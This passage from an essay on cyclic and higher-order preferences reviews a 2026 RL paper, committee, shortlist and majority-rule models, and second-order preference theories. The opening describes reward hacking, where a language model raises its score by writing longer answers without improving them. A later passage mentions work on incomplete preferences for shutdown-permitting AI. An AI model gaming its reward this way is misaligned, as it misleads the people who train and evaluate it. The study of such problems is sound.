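*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, May 2026) reports much larger gains. The paper addresses reward hacking, in which a language model learns to raise its score without giving better answers, for instance by writing longer ones. It uses a general preference model with six coordinates, grouped into three pairs called dimensions.

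For each prompt, the language model being trained writes eight answers. In each dimension, the method averages an answer's margins over the other seven and rescales these averages so that no dimension dominates. It then combines an answer's rescaled averages into one number and makes answers with higher numbers more likely. A monitor reduces the weight of any dimension that starts to account for too much of the variation.

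Umer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to its own, correcting for length. The table compares preference models of the same size under three training methods. The first two methods are older and train on successive batches of answers. In the last row, the Bradley-Terry version uses the standard method for training on groups of answers, and the other version uses the new method.

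| Training method | Bradley-Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play preference optimisation | 42.55% | 39.45% |
| General preference optimisation | 40.37% | 38.98% |
| Training on groups of fresh answers | 41.92% | 56.51% |

The new method scored 14.59 points higher than its Bradley-Terry counterpart and gave shorter answers. It also led on the three other benchmarks. But replacing scores with vectors made the results worse under both older methods, so the ability to represent cycles is unlikely to explain the gain by itself.

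Other results suggest that the way the method treats the dimensions matters. Rescaling them all together, instead of one at a time, cut the win rate to 52.34 percent. Removing the monitor lowered the win rate by 3.67 points. With only one dimension the win rate was 44.21 percent, even though one dimension has two coordinates, which are enough to represent a cycle like the tenant's. Most of the improvement came from adding the second and third dimensions.

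The averaging step also removes much of the information about cycles. Suppose a group had nine answers instead of eight, three each of A, B and C. The circular part of the margins would average to zero for each answer, leaving only the ranking part. Cycles can still influence training indirectly, because the averages change as the model starts to write some answers more often than others. If B becomes common, for example, A's average rises. Umer and colleagues do not measure this effect.

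They also do not compare their method with one that learns several ordinary scores, rescales each separately and adds them up. Such a method would treat quality as having several dimensions but could not represent a cycle. If it performed as well as theirs, the gain would not come from representing intransitive preferences.

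## The view that one agent holds several rankings

Adding up several scores produces another score, so it can never give a cycle, but other ways of combining transitive rankings can. The tenant ranks the flats A > B > C by rent, B > C > A by size and C > A > B by commute. Each ranking is transitive, and her cycle appears only when she combines them.

The mixture model also gives a person several rankings, but it draws one at random for each choice. A model can instead combine the rankings by a fixed rule, which determines the preferences the model can express.

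### Deciding by majority

The tenant prefers whichever of two flats ranks higher on most of her criteria. This rule can produce a cycle even when every majority is large. Suppose there are ten flats and ten criteria. The first criterion ranks the flats in order from 1 to 10, and each later criterion takes the previous ranking and moves its top flat to the bottom. Flat 1 then beats flat 2 on nine of the ten criteria, flat 2 beats flat 3 on nine, and so on up to flat 10, which beats flat 1 on nine. Nurmi (2014) notes in *Are we done with preference rankings?* that with n options and n criteria the margin can reach n - 1 to 1.

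Majority rule can also produce any other pattern of pairwise preferences, as McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved. The theorem is about voters, but the rankings could equally belong to one person. According to *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017), McGarvey's construction uses exactly two rankings for each preference. To get X over Y, for example, we can add these two:

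- X, Y, then all the other options in some order
- all the other options in the reverse order, then X, Y

A preference for X over Y can be represented by two rankings that both place X above Y but disagree about every other pair. The first ranking puts X and Y ahead of the remaining options, and the second puts them after those options, which appear in reverse order. The disagreements cancel, so the two rankings add two votes for X over Y and leave the margin for every other pair unchanged. Repeating this for every pair builds the whole pattern of preferences, and any pair left out is a tie.

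For the tenant's cycle, the construction gives six rankings.

| Preference | Rankings added |
|---|---|
| A over B | A, B, C and C, A, B |
| B over C | B, C, A and A, B, C |
| C over A | C, A, B and B, C, A |

These are her rankings by rent, size and commute, each appearing twice.

Ten flats would need 90 rankings this way, which is no improvement on listing the 45 preferences. Later constructions need far fewer. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that the number of rankings needed to cover every pattern on n options grows only in proportion to n/log n. Three rankings cover every pattern without ties on up to seven options. Eight options have 6,880 such patterns, counting those that differ only in the options' names as one, and three rankings cover all but 96. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan,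 2026) shows that five rankings cover every pattern on up to 12 options but miss some on 22.

If the number of criteria is not limited, majority rule can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences. Pairwise preferences can show that someone does not follow a majority of three criteria, but only if she compares at least eight options. For five criteria, she would have to compare at least 13.

Even with only two options, the result of majority rule can also depend on what counts as a vote. In an example from Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, someone compares candidates X and Y in three policy areas, using five criteria in each. On three of the criteria, X is better in two of the three areas. On the other two criteria, Y is better in every area. If each criterion counts as one vote, X wins three to two. But Y is ahead on three of the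 five criteria within each area, so Y wins all three votes if each area counts as one. Nurmi concludes that a reasonable person might have no preference between the candidates.

### Requiring unanimity

If the tenant preferred one flat to another only when all her rankings agreed, her preferences could not form a cycle, because every ranking would have to contain that cycle and no ranking can. Her preferences would instead have gaps where the rankings disagreed, as they would with a family of utility functions.

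The best-known use of this rule is John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019), which models people, markets and other systems as committees whose members each have a utility function. In its main example, a committee of two chooses pizza toppings. One member always wants pepperoni and the other always wants mushrooms. Both agree to any change that adds a topping, but if the pizza has only one, the member who wants it vetoes swapping it for the other, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has.

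Wentworth argues that committees of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided the preferences contain no cycles and an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The minimum number of members is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. Wentworth excludes cycles on the grounds that an agent with cyclic preferences wastes resources.

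The essay also covers preferences that depend on the past. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, and Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits each city into versions according to where the traveller came from, much as Broome split Maurice's options. Unlike a utility function for Maurice, a committee does not have to rank outcomes that he could never choose between.

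Wentworth later doubted that such gaps would last. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) responds to a proposal by Elliott Thornley, who hoped to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down. The paper argues that a committee with incomplete preferences will tend to make agreements that complete them. In its example, one member ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and the other ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom.

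Suppose a committee of two has a mushroom pizza and can get pepperoni only by swapping to anchovy first. One member will veto the swap to anchovy, and the other would veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They are stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni. They would gain by agreeing in advance to accept both swaps, which amounts to ranking pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. A single utility function could then represent the committee's preferences over these three pizzas.

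### Applying one ranking after another

A person can also apply her rankings in sequence. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) describes an arbitrator who must pick one of three allocations, A, B or C, and who thinks A is fairer than B and B fairer than C. C Pareto-dominates A, meaning that C is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. No other pair is related this way. The arbitrator first discards any Pareto-dominated allocation and then picks the fairest of the rest.

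| Available | Left after the first step | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | A |
| B and C | B and C | B |
| A and C | C | C |
| A, B and C | B and C | B |

The pairwise choices form the tenant's cycle, although each step uses a transitive criterion. Manzini and Mariotti call this procedure a rational shortlist method. Unlike the cycle alone, it predicts what the tenant chooses when all three options are available.

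That choice also helps identify the procedure. Someone who discarded B whenever A was available, and then ranked the options B, C, A, would make the same pairwise choices as the arbitrator but would pick C from all three. Someone who discarded C whenever B was available, and then ranked them C, A, B, would also make those pairwise choices but would pick A from all three.

The criterion in the first step has to leave some pairs undecided. If it ranked all the options, only one would remain, and the person would choose as if she had a single utility function.

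Tversky's lexicographic semiorder fits this description. With a threshold of 2/24, someone choosing among all five lotteries would first discard any lottery whose chance of winning is more than 2/24 below that of another. Lottery e has a chance of 11/24, so she discards a and b. From the shortlist of c, d and e, she then chooses c because it has the largest prize, $4.50. This procedure selects a lottery even though her pairwise preferences did not identify a winner.

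The method also rules out some behaviour. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit a shortlist exactly when they meet two conditions:

- An option that a person chooses from each of two menus is also her choice from the combined menu.
- If she chooses steak over fish when they are the only dishes, and also chooses steak from a long menu that includes fish, then she does not choose fish from a shorter version of that menu that still has steak.

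A commuter who takes route B over A and over C, but takes A when all three are open, violates the condition on combined menus. Longer sequences of criteria cannot explain these choices either, because the first criterion that separates B from each rival must favour B, so B eliminates each rival before that rival can eliminate B. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices which no single ranking can explain always include a pairwise cycle, an option that, like B, beats every rival in pairs but is rejected when all are available, or both. Of these two patterns, a sequence of criteria can explain only cycles.

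Choices can cycle even when every criterion is transitive. Manzini and Mariotti allow intransitive criteria, but the arbitrator's are transitive, and Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, find that cycles still arise in general when a transitive criterion is applied first and an ordinary ranking second.

### A different ranking for each menu

In shortlisting models, a person applies the same criteria in the same order to every menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) drop this restriction in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. In their model, a set of rankings explains a person's choices if, for every menu, at least one ranking places her choice above everything else available.

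Any choices from menus drawn from N options can be explained by N - 1 rankings. Let b be an option that the person does not choose when all N are available. Each other option has a ranking that places it first and b second. If she chooses an option other than b from some menu, the ranking that starts with that option explains the choice. If she chooses b, the menu must lack some option x, so b is the best available option in the ranking that starts with x.

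Suppose the tenant makes the same choices as the arbitrator, including B from all three flats. With A as the option b, the two rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B. The first explains why she chooses B over C and B from all three. The second explains why she chooses C over A and A over B.

A model that allows any number of rankings can explain any choices, so no choices could refute it. Kalai and colleagues recognise this and propose counting the rankings an explanation needs, treating explanations with fewer rankings as more meaningful. They also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N - 1 rankings falls towards zero, so a pattern that needs only a few is unusual.

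Counting rankings works well in one of their examples, which comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner chooses chicken when the only other dish is steak, but chooses steak when frog's legs are on the menu too. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The switch is also sensible, since frog's legs may be a sign of a good kitchen.

In other cases the number of rankings is misleading. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps to avoid looking greedy, needs log₂N rankings, rounded up, so she needs three for eight slices and ten for a thousand, although her rule never changes. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale needs more than N - 6√N rankings, which for large N is almost as many as arbitrary choices would need. Kalai and colleagues admit that counting rankings is crude, and note that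 the smallest set of rankings does not match any intuitive explanation of either rule.

With three options, the number of rankings needed does not distinguish a cycle from other departures from a single ranking. The tenant's choices and the commuter's both require two rankings, but the shortlist method can explain only the tenant's.

### Sure judgements and hard choices

Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, start from the fact that some choices are easier than others. Most people would take $10 over $5 without hesitation but might be unsure which of two complicated lotteries they prefer. Nishimura and Ok therefore use two relations to describe a person's preferences. The first contains the judgements she is sure of, and is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The second contains her actual choices from pairs, and covers every pair but may be intransitive.

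Two conditions connect what the agent is sure of with what she is willing to choose. If she is sure that X is better than Y, she always chooses X over Y. And if she is willing to choose X over Y, and is sure that Y is at least as good as Z, she must be willing to choose X over Z. The same applies if she is sure that X is at least as good as Y and is willing to choose Y over Z.

It follows that cycles of three arise only from hard choices, because a person cannot be sure of any preference in such a cycle. If the tenant were sure that C is better than A, she would have to be willing to choose B over A, since she chooses B over C. But she always chooses A over B. The arbitrator's cycle violates this condition if he is sure that C is better than A, which seems likely when C helps someone and harms nobody. Nishimura and Ok's model therefore excludes a cycle that the shortlist method was meant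 to explain.

They prove that any such pair of relations can come from a set of transitive relations inside the person. She is sure that X is at least as good as Y when all of these relations place X at least as high as Y, and she is willing to choose X over Y when at least one does. Three relations are enough for the tenant, one containing only A over B, one only B over C, and one only C over A.

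These inner relations can produce a cycle only because they have gaps. If each of them ranked all three flats, the tenant would always choose A over B only if none of them placed B at least as high as A, which means that all of them would place A above B. Rankings that agree in this way on every choice cannot produce a cycle.

To choose from a larger menu, the person first discards any option that is surely worse than another. She then chooses from the top cycle, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. For the tenant, the top cycle contains all three flats, so the model does not predict which one she takes. If she also considers a fourth flat, D, that loses narrowly to each of the others, the model predicts that she will not choose it, even though she is not sure that it is worse than any of them. If D instead beat A, it would join the top cycle.

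### Whether the inner rankings are real

All these models derive rankings from choices, and several sets of rankings usually fit the same choices. Manzini and Mariotti give a method for constructing the two criteria of a shortlist. For the arbitrator's four choices, it produces a first criterion that places B above C and C above A, and a second that is the cycle itself. These criteria reproduce every choice, but they have nothing to do with who gains or what is fair.

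Majority rule has the same problem. The ten preferences that Tversky's rule predicts for the five lotteries could also come from a majority of these three rankings:

- a, b, c, d, e
- c, d, e, a, b
- e, b, d, a, c

The top ranking orders the lotteries by the size of the prize, but the other two don't match any obvious feature of the lotteries. We also couldn't replace one of them with the ranking by chance of winning, e, d, c, b, a. That ranking conflicts with seven of the ten preferences, and any ranking conflicts with at least three, so the three rankings together would have at least 13 conflicts. But each preference can conflict with at most one of the three rankings, so there can be no more than ten conflicts. Someone who actually compares chances and prizes can therefore be represented as a committee of three in which no member ranks the lotteries by chance of winning alone.

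A person's choices may not even reveal how their rankings are combined. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) models a person as a set of inner voters, who don't need to have consistent rankings. Each voter may approve several options on a menu or none, and the person finds an option acceptable if more than a fixed share of the voters approve it.

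Alcantud and colleagues prove that the size of the share does not affect which behaviour the model allows. Whether one vote is enough or a majority is needed, the only requirement is that an option acceptable on one menu stays acceptable on any smaller menu that includes it. The two rules usually need different minimum numbers of voters, but an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which rule the person uses. The model predicts that the tenant will reject all three flats when she sees them together, because each is unacceptable when its rival is the only alternative.

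In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth goes further and proposes that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers. The essay predicts that a full scan of a person's brain would be more likely to reveal several negotiating optimisers than a single one. The theorem about committees does not support this prediction, since it shows only that a committee could have the same preferences. The committee model is better supported for markets and families, whose members exist whether or not the model is useful.

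Outside evidence about a person's criteria can make the inner rankings more credible. Anyone can check which of the tenant's flats is cheapest, largest or closest to work, and her majority rule predicts how her preferences will change if she stops commuting.

Such evidence can also rule out a rival model, in which the tenant uses rent, size and commute one after another and ignores differences below some threshold on each. The first criterion to separate any of the flats must separate the two that are furthest apart on it. On rent, these are A and C, and A is better. On size, they are A and B, and B is better. On commute, they are B and C, and C is better. In each of these pairs, she rejects the flat that is better on that criterion. No order of the three criteria and no choice of thresholds can therefore produce her cyclic preferences, although a shortlist based on other criteria could.

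## The view that people also have preferences about their own preferences

A person with several inner rankings may also care which one determines her choices. In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants a drug and takes it, but wishes she didn't want it. Her desire for the drug is first-order, and her desire to be free of that desire is second-order because it is about another desire. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, attributes much of the essay's influence to this idea.

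Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A doctor might want to crave a drug, to understand addicted patients, without wanting to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to refrain, and Frankfurt called this kind of want a second-order volition. He used the term "wantons" for creatures that have desires but do not care which ones they act on. In a passage quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich gives babies and non-human animals as examples.

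### Jeffrey's smoker

A second-order preference is a preference between having one preference and having another. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced a notation for these in 1974. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains that Jeffrey's connective, "Pref", joins two sentences. The result is also a sentence, so it can stand on either side of another "Pref".

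Jeffrey's example is a heavy smoker, whose case Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, describes as the first formal illustration of second-order preference. She has two preferences:

smoke Pref abstain

(abstain Pref smoke) Pref (smoke Pref abstain)

A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining but would rather have the opposite preference. These two preferences do not contradict each other or form a cycle, because the first is between two acts and the second is between two preferences.

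A utility function that assigns 1 to smoking and 0 to abstaining could fit an unwilling smoker, who wishes she did not prefer smoking; a willing smoker, who is glad that she does; and a wanton, who has no view about her preference. All three smoke when they have the choice. But the function does not predict how they would respond to a pill that could make them prefer abstaining. The unwilling smoker would want to take it, the willing smoker would refuse it, and the wanton would not care what it did to her preferences.

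Stanovich says that such a smoker lacks what the philosopher Robert Nozick called "rational integration", and that mismatches like hers help explain why humans often violate the axioms of rational choice more than bees do. But the mismatch can violate transitivity only if it affects her choices, for example by making her smoke on some days and throw her cigarettes away on others.

### Sen's rankings of rankings

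The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to moral judgement. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he objected that economists give each person one ranking and expect it to describe her interests, her welfare, her view of what she should do and her actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

Sen was especially interested in commitment. *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016) defines a commitment as a reason for acting that doesn't depend on what the person gains or loses. If people act on commitments, their choices do not show what is good for them.

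The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one for her own preferences and one for her ethical preferences. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen welcomed this but pointed out that two rankings give a person no basis for choosing when they conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank the rankings.

Suppose someone receives a bonus and can keep it, give half to charity or give it all away.

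| Ranking | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own interests | Keep it | Give half | Give it all |
| Her actual choices | Give half | Keep it | Give it all |
| Her moral ideal | Give it all | Give half | Keep it |

She might judge her ideal ranking the best, her actual one second and the purely self-interested one worst. We could tell that she falls short of her ideal just by comparing it with what she does. The ranking of rankings also shows that she thinks better of her actual preferences than of pure self-interest. It does not predict what she will do, since she puts the ideal first but still gives only half.

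A full ranking of rankings can be very large, since ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings without ties. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) develops Sen's suggestion on a smaller scale by letting a person rank single comparisons, such as "A over B". Ten options give only 90 such comparisons. If she adopts a new preference that conflicts with her old ones, for example by forming a cycle with them, her ranking of the comparisons determines which to give up.

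### A logic for liking people who like others

Jiang and Naumov (2024), in *A logic of higher-order preferences*, study preferences between people. In their logic, someone likes a property if she prefers every person who has it to every person who lacks it. If p stands for "is a philosopher", then Lp is true of anyone who likes philosophers in this sense. Lp is itself a property of people, so someone can like it too. LLp is true of anyone who likes those who like philosophers.

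Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with a saying attributed to Steve Jobs about employees graded from A to D. According to the saying, A players recruit people of their own grade, while B and C players each recruit from the grade below theirs. If these choices reflect their preferences, and D players have none, only C players like D players. B players prefer C players to everyone else, so they like those who like D players.

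The logic's most distinctive axiom is Coherence of Preferences. If someone likes two properties, one of the properties must imply the other. Suppose a person likes philosophers and likes vegetarians. If there were a philosopher who ate meat and a vegetarian who was not a philosopher, she would have to prefer each to the other, which is impossible.

Jiang and Naumov prove that their axioms and rules of inference yield exactly the formulas that are true of every agent in every model with finitely many agents. They also prove that an algorithm can decide whether any given formula is one of these formulas.

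In this logic, a person can like those who like sober people without liking sober people herself. Since she is one of the people she ranks, she then ranks everyone who likes sober people above herself. Jeffrey's smoker is similar, but she compares preferences she might have, not people. To represent her directly, the model would have to treat her possible selves as separate agents. The model also requires each agent's preferences to be transitive, so no agent can have cyclic preferences.

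### Ji's model of the act of choosing

Ji brings second-order preferences closer to observable choice. In this model, preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one held it. A person ranks acts of choosing, written (x, A), where x is the option chosen from menu A. The choices may be her own or someone else's, such as her child's.

Ji's key axiom, Relativity, requires that any two menus each have an option such that choosing one is exactly as good as choosing the other. This separates the quality of a choice from the quality of the menu. Someone who takes $10 when the alternative is nothing shows a preference for money, while someone who takes $20 when the alternative is $30 does not, even though the second person gets more money.

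Ji proves that Relativity and seven other axioms hold exactly when the value of an act of choosing has the form

V(x, A) = v(x) - v(r(A)).

The function v gives the judge's ideal ranking of the options, and r(A) is the reference option against which she measures choices from menu A. The other axioms, which include completeness, transitivity and independence, require the ideal ranking to be the same for every menu. Menus can include lotteries over their options.

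In one of Ji's examples, a parent assigns an ideal value of 10 to homework, 2 to playing outside and 0 to watching television. Bob can do homework or watch television, and he does homework 55 percent of the time, so his choices have an average ideal value of 5.5. Cindy can play outside or watch television, and she always plays outside.

| Parent's reference option | Value of Bob's choice | Value of Cindy's choice |
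|---|---|---|
| Best on the menu | 5.5 - 10 = -4.5 | 2 - 2 = 0 |
| Worst on the menu | 5.5 - 0 = 5.5 | 2 - 0 = 2 |

Both references are consistent with the same ideal ranking, but Cindy's choice looks better under the first and Bob's looks better under the second. Ji calls the second attitude libertarian and the first paternalistic, because under the first no choice can be better than having no choice at all.

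The reference can also depend on how the judge expects someone to behave. Suppose a person must divide money with a stranger and can choose $5 each, or $6 for herself and $4 for the stranger. She expects herself to be selfish but thinks she should care about the stranger's share. Ji's formula for this case sets the reference at 4, so choosing the equal split has a value of 5 - 4 = 1, which Ji interprets as pride. If the menu also includes $7 each, the reference rises to 7, and taking the $7 split has a value of zero because it involves no sacrifice. Someone who cares enough about pride might therefore remove the best outcome from the menu. Ji proposes experiments to test this prediction but reports no results.

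The model can also rank whole preference relations. It scores each relation by adding up the ideal values of the preferred option in each pair. If x, y and z have ideal values of 3, 2 and 1, then the ranking x, y, z scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, and x, z, y scores 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The formula applies to every complete relation, including cyclic ones.

Because Ji defines second-order preferences through behaviour, the basic model leaves out part of what interested Frankfurt. Someone who has given up smoking but still hates her craving already behaves as if she preferred abstaining. Her remaining wish is about her state of mind, and Ji treats that as a second-order desire rather than a preference.

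### Whether a rational person must prefer her own preferences

In a 2018 paper in *Noûs*, the philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo rejected Jeffrey's way of modelling the unwilling addict. He argued that, under plausible assumptions, even a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has.

One way to reconstruct the argument is to value preferences by the choices they lead to. It needs three assumptions:

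- Her preferences matter to her only because of the choices they produce.
- She would choose whatever she preferred.
- She judges those choices by the preferences she has now.

Let u be her present utility function, and let P(A) be the chance that she will face menu A. If she had some other utility function w, she would choose the option c(w, A) from that menu. The value to her of having w is then

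Σ P(A)u(c(w, A)),

where the sum runs over the menus she might face. Her present function always selects an option with the highest u, so no other function can have a greater value. Another function has a lower value if there is any chance that it would make her choose something she now considers worse.

Jeffrey's smoker values smoking at 1 and abstaining at 0. Her preference determines which she does, so she should be glad that she prefers smoking.

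The first assumption is doubtful, because preferences can affect a person's life in other ways. Abstaining may be miserable for someone who craves a cigarette and pleasant for someone who doesn't. The smoker could then value the four combinations of act and preference like this:

| | Prefers smoking | Prefers abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 2 | 0 |
| Abstains | 1 | 3 |

Given her current preference, her better option is to smoke, which has a value of 2. If she preferred abstaining, she would abstain, which would have a value of 3. She therefore has good reason to want to prefer abstaining, and one utility function over the combinations of preference and action represents her whole situation.

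Bricker (2014), in *Prudence*, gives another reason for wanting different preferences. He argues that a prudent person, whenever possible, makes himself want what he will get. A tenant who prefers flat A but has to live in flat B might be happier if she came to prefer B. This change would not affect any choice, so if preferences mattered only for the choices they produce, she would have no reason to care about it.

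These cases don't fully answer the argument, because Frankfurt's addict might reject her craving even if it caused her no discomfort. A better reply for her case is to deny the third assumption. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) points out that theorists usually take a person's preferences as the standard for judging her actions, often without saying so. If they give up that standard, her preferences can misrepresent what she aims at. Suppose that by the smoker's true standard, abstaining is worth 1 and smoking 0. Preferring to abstain then leads to the better result, so by the same reasoning she should want that preference.

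This reply creates a problem for preference-based models. If the smoker's preferences can misrepresent her standard, a modeller needs another way to find out what it is. Her second-order preference might be evidence of it, but she could be mistaken about that too.

A model could avoid this problem by treating the conflict as a change of preference over time. In the paper's main example, someone on a coffee break prefers watching one episode of a television show to none, and none to two. After one episode she prefers to watch a second, and after two she wishes she had stopped at one. At the start she can want her later self to keep her present preferences, which is consistent with Pérez Carballo's conclusion. But a change over time doesn't describe an addict who rejects her craving at the moment she acts on it.

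### Whether second-order preferences need a separate level

Bruckner (2011), in *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality*, accepts that people have preferences about their preferences but argues that these bear only on actions that would change or maintain a person's preferences. In his view, they neither override her first-order preferences nor add weight to the ones she wants to have. The smoker's second-order preference is therefore a reason to take the pill, but not in itself a reason to refuse the next cigarette.

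A higher-order attitude is not always wiser than the desire it concerns. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined wanting a Porsche, wanting to be rid of that desire, and then deciding that he should give up the second desire because it was spoiling his fun. Self-control does not always require a higher-order desire either. Ji reports an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which someone resists a piece of cake as a compromise between two first-order desires.

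Bruckner concludes that second-order preferences belong in a person's ordinary ranking, along with everything else she cares about. The four values in the smoker's table show how this could work. Taking the pill moves her from smoking and preferring to smoke, worth 2, to abstaining and preferring to abstain, worth 3. She should take it if its drawbacks amount to less than 1, and no preference has to override another.

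This seems right about authority, but a model still needs second-order preferences. The smoker's table works only because it ranks combinations of acts and preferences. If a modeller kept only the acts, the pill would again make no sense. Bruckner's single ranking therefore has to contain the same information that Jeffrey put into nested sentences.

Ji replies to such doubts by arguing that earlier work focused too narrowly on a single choice, such as whether to smoke. On a fixed menu the reference r(A) never changes, so a second-order preference looks like an ordinary one until the menu varies. To include people who also care about outcomes, Ji adds an ordinary utility to V. Suppose smoking has an ordinary utility of 3 and an ideal value of 0, abstaining has an ordinary utility of 0 and an ideal value of 2, and the smoker measures herself against the option with the highest ideal value on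 the menu. If she can only smoke, the total is 3. If she can also abstain, she still smokes, but the total falls to 3 + 0 - 2 = 1. She would rather not have the option of abstaining, because turning it down makes her feel guilty. A willing smoker, who gives both acts the same ideal value, would not mind having the option.

Someone who agrees with Bruckner could describe this as an ordinary preference between smoking with an alternative and smoking without one, much as Broome redescribed Maurice's holidays, because Ji's total is a single utility function over acts of choosing. But Ji's model does more than relabel the outcomes. It applies the same ideal values to every menu, so its predictions can turn out to be wrong.

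A single ranking can also hide why someone wants a different preference. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* separates the preferences that a person identifies with from those she doesn't. Two smokers could have the same four values in the table for different reasons. One finds it unpleasant to abstain while craving a cigarette, and the other rejects the craving because it isn't part of who she wants to be. If a drug removed the discomfort but left the craving, the first smoker would have no further reason to want to lose the craving, but the second still would.

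## Whether preferences about preferences can capture a cycle

Jeffrey's smoker has a preference she would rather not have, but her preferences contain no cycle. The tenant, who prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A, might also wish her preferences were different. A ranking of preference relations could describe how she feels about her cycle. More ambitiously, it could be used to determine which preference she should give up, or to explain why she has a cycle.

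### Describing an attitude to a cycle

Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho (2025), in *Measuring Differences of Opinion*, develop a theory of hyperpreferences, which are complete rankings of preference relations. The theory allows a person to prefer either of two options, be indifferent between them, or leave them unranked. Three flats form three pairs with four possibilities each, so there are 4³, or 64, possible relations, and a hyperpreference ranks all of them, including the cyclic ones.

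Nobody could report such a ranking for more than a few options, so the theory infers it from the person's ordinary preferences. It uses three axioms:

- Independence: a disagreement about one pair of options counts the same, whatever else two relations agree or disagree about.
- Disagreement aversion: if one relation departs from her preferences in certain ways, and another departs in all the same ways and at least one more, she prefers the first relation.
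- Symmetry: if she is indifferent between two options, or has not ranked them, she minds equally whether a relation places one or the other on top.

Nana Noumi and colleagues prove that these axioms hold exactly when she ranks relations by adding up weights. Each pair of options has positive weights for the different kinds of disagreement, such as a reversed preference or a preference replaced by indifference, and she prefers relations with lower totals. Suppose that every reversal has a weight of 1. Leaving aside relations with ties or gaps, the tenant's hyperpreference is then:

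| Total weight | Relations |
|---|---|
| 0 | Her own cycle |
| 1 | The rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B |
| 2 | The rankings A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A |
| 3 | The opposite cycle |

Under disagreement aversion, the tenant ranks her own cycle above every other preference relation, whatever the weights are, because it is the only relation that never disagrees with her. Disagreement aversion therefore rules out a tenant who would rather have a consistent ranking. It also rules out Jeffrey's smoker, who prefers to smoke but wishes he preferred not to.

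The axiom is more plausible for the theory's main purpose, measuring how satisfied someone is with a ranking that other people adopt. If a manager ranks three job candidates, a colleague with a different ranking will usually want the manager's to be closer to her own. But even here, she has no reason under the axioms to object to a cycle. With equal weights, each of the three voters in Condorcet's example prefers the majority cycle to either of the other voters' rankings, because the cycle reverses only one of her preferences and each of those rankings reverses two.

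We could drop disagreement aversion and allow negative weights. If reversing her preference for C over A had a negative weight and the other reversals had positive ones, the tenant would most prefer the ranking A, B, C. This captures a dislike of one of her preferences, but not a dislike of having a cycle. If she would rather have any of the three nearest rankings than her cycle, each single reversal must have a negative weight. The opposite cycle, which makes all three reversals, would then be the best relation.

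Ji's formula for scoring preference relations has a similar limitation, because it also adds up a value for each pair. If A, B and C have ideal values of 3, 2 and 1, the tenant's cycle scores 6, which is lower than the ranking A, B, C (8) but higher than the ranking B, C, A (5).

A model that describes an objection to cycles as such must also drop independence, because no single preference is cyclic. For example, the model could count reversals and add a penalty of 1.5 to any relation that contains a cycle. The three nearest rankings would then score 1, the tenant's cycle 1.5, the other three rankings 2 and the opposite cycle 4.5. This tenant would reverse one preference to escape her cycle, but not two. A second-order ranking can therefore describe her discomfort, but only if the modeller builds a dislike of cycles into it.

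### Repairing a cycle by reversing preferences

A tenant who wants to get rid of the cycle in her preferences still has to decide how, and one natural policy is to change as little as possible. According to *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023), the most standard way to measure the distance between two relations is to count the pairs on which they disagree. By this measure, three rankings are equally close to her cycle.

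| Preference she reverses | Resulting ranking | Criterion that gives the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Rent |
| A over B | B, C, A | Size |
| B over C | C, A, B | Commute |

Reversing one preference to remove her cycle thus gives the same result as letting a single criterion decide. A second-order preference can determine which preference to reverse. If she most wants to be someone who chooses by size, she should reverse her preference for A over B.

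Unequal margins can also determine a ranking. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 3 for C over A, giving up the weakest preference, A over B, again leaves B, C, A. Hyperpreferences give the same ranking if the weights for reversing the three preferences are 1, 2 and 3, because B, C, A then has a total of 1, the lowest of any ranking. The theory can therefore select a ranking to replace the cycle, although it implies that she would rather keep the cycle.

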